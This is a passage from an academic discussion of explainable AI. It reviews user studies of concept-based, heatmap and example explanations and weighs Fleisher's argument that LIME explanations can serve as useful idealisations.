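Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, compared concept-based explanations with plain examples, which were images shown with the model's predictions. They generated images in which they could control how much each attribute mattered to a model, and asked 240 people to identify the attributes that mattered. People who saw only the examples did better than those who saw concept-based explanations. A third kind of explanation, which showed how an image would have to change for the prediction to change,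 worked about as well as the examples and helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

This is a problem for surrogate features, since concept-based explanations were supposed to be readable. The study tested only one form of concept explanation, on artificial images, so concepts may still help in other settings. But it shows that plain examples are a necessary comparison, because without them researchers could credit the explanation with something people learned from the images.

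Pixel scores have also had mixed results. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested them on 1,150 people in three realistic situations and found that their usefulness varied widely. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a strict design for this kind of test. After five practice examples, participants predicted a classifier's answers for seven new images. In one task the classifier had learned from a biased set of husky and wolf photographs, so anyone who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict it badly. People who saw a heatmap unrelated to the classifier predicted its answers less accurately than people who saw no explanation.

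Testers also need to include cases that the model gets wrong. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a survey, reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on a model's predictions, even incorrect ones. In a study that measured only agreement with the model, this increased reliance would count as a success.

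*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) measured both agreement and accuracy. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs, with a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. They could see the model's concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and change them to see the effect on its diagnosis. The model diagnosed about 70 per cent of the photographs correctly. Participants agreed with it 82 per cent of the time when they left the concepts alone, which suggests too much trust. When they changed a concept, they agreed with its original diagnosis 66 per cent of the time. Changing concepts may have made them more cautious, or they may have changed concepts mainly when they already had doubts.

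One group also saw heatmaps of the relevant pixels. These participants were right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.0 per cent for those who saw only concepts. Twelve people are too few to establish such a difference, but the result does not support replacing pixel scores entirely with concepts.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, raised the share of correct moves from 84.6 to 91.0 per cent when the model was accurate and from 78.1 to 81.4 per cent when it was less accurate. Letting people change the concepts made them agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their play. In both studies, participants' corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers, so the model was probably not combining the concepts as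 a person would.

### Plausible stories and idealised models

Critics of such explanations, including Rudin, argue that a readable account of an unreadable model is only a plausible story. LIME's weighted sum works nothing like a neural network and does not match all of the network's predictions. The critics therefore argue that such an account cannot provide much understanding of the network and may make people wrongly believe they understand it.

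The philosopher Fleisher replied in 2022 that both defects are real but the conclusion does not follow, because many good scientific models have them too. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. It is inaccurate under some conditions, but students who learn it still understand something about gases. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food. These false assumptions, called idealisations, remove complications that would hide the pattern of interest, which in the bat model is that sharing benefits a bat when others return the favour.

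Fleisher argues that LIME idealises in the same ways. Its weighted sum is simple enough to follow. A coefficient of zero indicates that a feature makes no important difference, much as the gas law leaves out the forces between molecules. LIME concentrates on small changes to one case, which highlights the changes that a loan applicant could realistically make. Fleisher accepts that explanation methods often disagree with each other and that people can manipulate them, and therefore concludes only that nothing rules out understanding in principle. Each explanation still has to be justified as a scientific model is, for instance by making correct predictions.

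The critics' argument depends on a general rule that an inaccurate account which works differently from its subject cannot provide significant understanding, and the gas law is a convincing counterexample. But an idealisation is safe only if its users know roughly where it stops working. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, and they have more accurate equations for those conditions. The applicants in the penalised district are not told where their explanation fails. It leaves out what decided their outcome, so the critics fairly describe it as a plausible story.

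The comparison with the gas law is also weaker for coefficients that LIME sets to zero. Physicists leave out the forces between molecules because they have good reason to think the effect is small, but LIME may set a coefficient to zero only because the feature ranked eleventh and the user asked for ten. Fleisher's defence is stronger if the explanation states how much of the prediction the omitted features account for.

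Before an explanation that uses surrogate features can count as a useful idealisation, someone also has to check the features themselves against a separate measurement. Fleisher's examples depend on the assumption that the quantities in the model are what their names suggest. Thermometers and pressure gauges measure temperature and pressure independently of the gas law, but a concept score comes from a forward map that may be wrong. For example, the bird classifier's scores for body parts often depended on the head.
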